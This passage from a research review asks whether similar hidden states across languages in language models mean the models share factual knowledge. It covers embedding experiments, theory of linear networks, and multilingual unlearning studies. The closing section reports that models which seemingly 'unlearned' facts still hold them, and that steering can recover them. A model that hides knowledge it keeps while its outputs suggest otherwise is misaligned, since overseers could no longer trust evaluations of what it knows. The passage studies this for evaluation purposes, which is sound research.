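| Identical starting embeddings | 78.6% | 0.939 | 0.957 | 0.854 | 0.960 |

With ordinary training, the two copies developed similar shapes. A linear map fitted to 80% of the tokens brought the rest to an average cosine of 0.560 with their counterparts. Without the map, corresponding tokens were almost perpendicular. The two copies were no more alike in shape than embeddings from separately trained models, so the similarity probably came from learning the same language twice.

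This result supports using cosine similarity rather than measures of shape for questions about shared knowledge. CKA and neighbour agreement were already high in the model that shared nothing. The matched cosine was near zero in that model and much higher in both models that shared knowledge. Replacing cosine with CKA, as Mitra and Kumar recommend, would have hidden the most important difference between these models.

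Gaber and colleagues changed the similarity directly by forcing corresponding tokens to share some of their embedding coordinates. If the remaining coordinates are unrelated and all the coordinates are similar in size, the cosine is about equal to the fraction shared. The transfer score was 8.6% when 20% of the coordinates were shared, 82.7% at 50% and 95.8% at 90%. So similarity between embeddings can produce transfer, but the amount of transfer is far from proportional to the similarity. Sharing coordinates also does more than raise the cosine, because training on either token updates the embeddings of both.

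These cosines compare embeddings, or the unembedding vectors in the 7-billion-parameter model, rather than the middle-layer states that most research on shared meaning uses. Early layers can turn very different embeddings into similar states, as they must when a model represents a Chinese sentence and its English translation alike. The two copies of English might therefore have had similar middle-layer states even though their embeddings were unrelated. It would be especially useful to measure the cosine between those states. A high value would show that similar middle-layer states are not enough for sharing facts, and a low one would support the usual interpretation of the cosine.

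In the closest existing test, Gaber and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded similar activations for matching English and Arabic passages. They applied it to layer 4 alone or to seven layers throughout the network, depending on the version. The best transfer score was 2.5%, hardly different from the original 0.9%, since these scores are uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

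This counts against the idea that making hidden states more similar is enough to make a model share facts. But the paper does not report how similar the activations became. It also matched passages by relative position in translated documents, so some pairs may not have had the same meaning. The alignment training left out the invented facts, so the model may have learned to align the training passages without aligning anything about those facts.

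Giving the languages common tokens worked better. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent while keeping the Arabic word order, which raised transfer to 12.6%. When they shuffled the dictionary so that the words no longer matched in meaning, transfer fell to 3.0%. Even with the correct dictionary, most of the benefit of reading a fact in the other language was lost.

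### Why the same function can have different hidden states

The gap between similarity and use also has a mathematical basis. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps between them. The first matrix turns an input $x$ into a hidden state $h = W_1x$, and the second turns that state into an output:

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x.$$

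Multiplying every hidden state $h$ by an invertible matrix $Q$ changes no output if $W_2Q^{-1}$ replaces $W_2$, as in Cain's experiment on digit recognition. Braun and colleagues describe every pair of matrices that solves a given task equally well, including pairs that $Q$ alone cannot produce.

A network's hidden states can vary widely without changing its answers. In one example from Braun and colleagues, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a solution in which the hidden states of the items form the outline of an elephant. The network gives all the right answers, but the distances between its hidden states are unrelated to the hierarchy. Two networks can also have identical hidden states and compute different functions if their second matrices differ.

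The connection returns if the network solves the task as economically as possible. One such condition is that it minimises

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

the total squared size of its hidden states and output weights, where $X$ contains all the inputs. The hidden states are then unique apart from rotations and reflections, which do not affect cosines. In the hierarchy example, items that are closer in the hierarchy also have more similar states. Minimising the total squared size of both weight matrices gives a unique arrangement as well, though this one also reflects similarities between the inputs.

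Robustness to noise in the weights limits how a network can arrange its hidden states. An error in $W_1$, the weights that produce the hidden state, reaches the output through the output weights $W_2$, so large output weights magnify it. An error in $W_2$ is multiplied by the hidden state, so it has more effect when hidden states are large. A network that tolerates both kinds of error therefore needs small output weights and small hidden states. Good performance on new inputs and robustness to noise in the inputs do not impose this limit.

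In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found the same separation between function and similarity in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. In the simplest case, a neuron whose output weights are all zero cannot affect the answer, but its activity still counts in every similarity score. Adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons can make the similarity patterns of two networks almost uncorrelated, even though the networks compute exactly the same function. More spare neurons allow more variation. As in the linear case, requiring the weights to be as small as possible can restore a unique arrangement, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output.

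Neither proof covers transformers. A transformer's residual stream can contain components that later layers do not use, and these affect the cosine just as the unused neuron does. Training usually penalises large weights, which favours economical solutions, so there is some reason to expect similarity to reflect what a transformer does. This is not guaranteed, because the model may not reach the most economical solution.

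Almudévar and Ortega (2026) partly answer this question in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They prove that if two sets of states contain the same information about the inputs, they can support the same tasks. The reverse does not hold, since two sets can support the same task while differing in details that the task does not need. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with identical hidden states can compute different functions, because Almudévar and Ortega consider what the best possible readout could compute from the states, while Braun and colleagues consider what a network computes with the readout it has.

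The information that a readout can extract depends on how powerful it is. Let $H_V(Y)$ be the lowest average error that predictors of type $V$ can achieve on a task $Y$ without seeing a state, measured by the logarithmic loss used to train language models, and let $H_V(Y\mid Z)$ be the lowest error when they see the state $Z$. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_V(Z \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid Z).$$

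Two sets of states that differ under a simple readout may be equivalent under a more flexible one. For example, the embeddings of the two copies of English would have almost nothing in common under a readout that has to treat both copies alike, but much in common under one that can first apply a linear map.

Inside a single transformer, the later layers are the readout, and their weights are the same for every language. Activation patching directly tests whether those layers can use both languages' states without an added conversion. Almudévar and Ortega also show that one set of states may be able to replace another even when the reverse fails, so a patching study should copy states in both directions, for example English to Chinese and Chinese to English.

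### Similar states after a model stops giving the facts

Unlearning experiments, which train a model to stop revealing something it has learned, test this question in large language models. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about 200 invented authors, then trained the models to say they did not know the facts about two of these authors. The experiments used English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

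After Qwen learned the facts in English, unlearning them in English reduced its score on English questions about the two authors from 93 to about 3 out of 100. Xiang and colleagues compared the hidden states before and after unlearning and found that the early and middle layers had largely kept their alignment between languages. Most of the change was in the later layers. A model can therefore stop giving the facts even though the hidden states of translations remain highly similar in its middle layers.

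However, the models still contained the facts. Xiang and colleagues steered the models along the direction in which unlearning had moved their states and recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The same direction worked across languages. The preserved alignment was thus consistent with the knowledge that remained in the models, while their output had become misleading. The steering experiment was still needed to show that the facts remained, because translations can also have similar states due to their topic or wording.

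The scores before unlearning are a more direct reason not to infer shared knowledge from similar states. After learning the facts in English, Qwen scored 93 on English questions but only 10 to 15 on the same questions in the other four languages, even though its middle layers aligned the languages.
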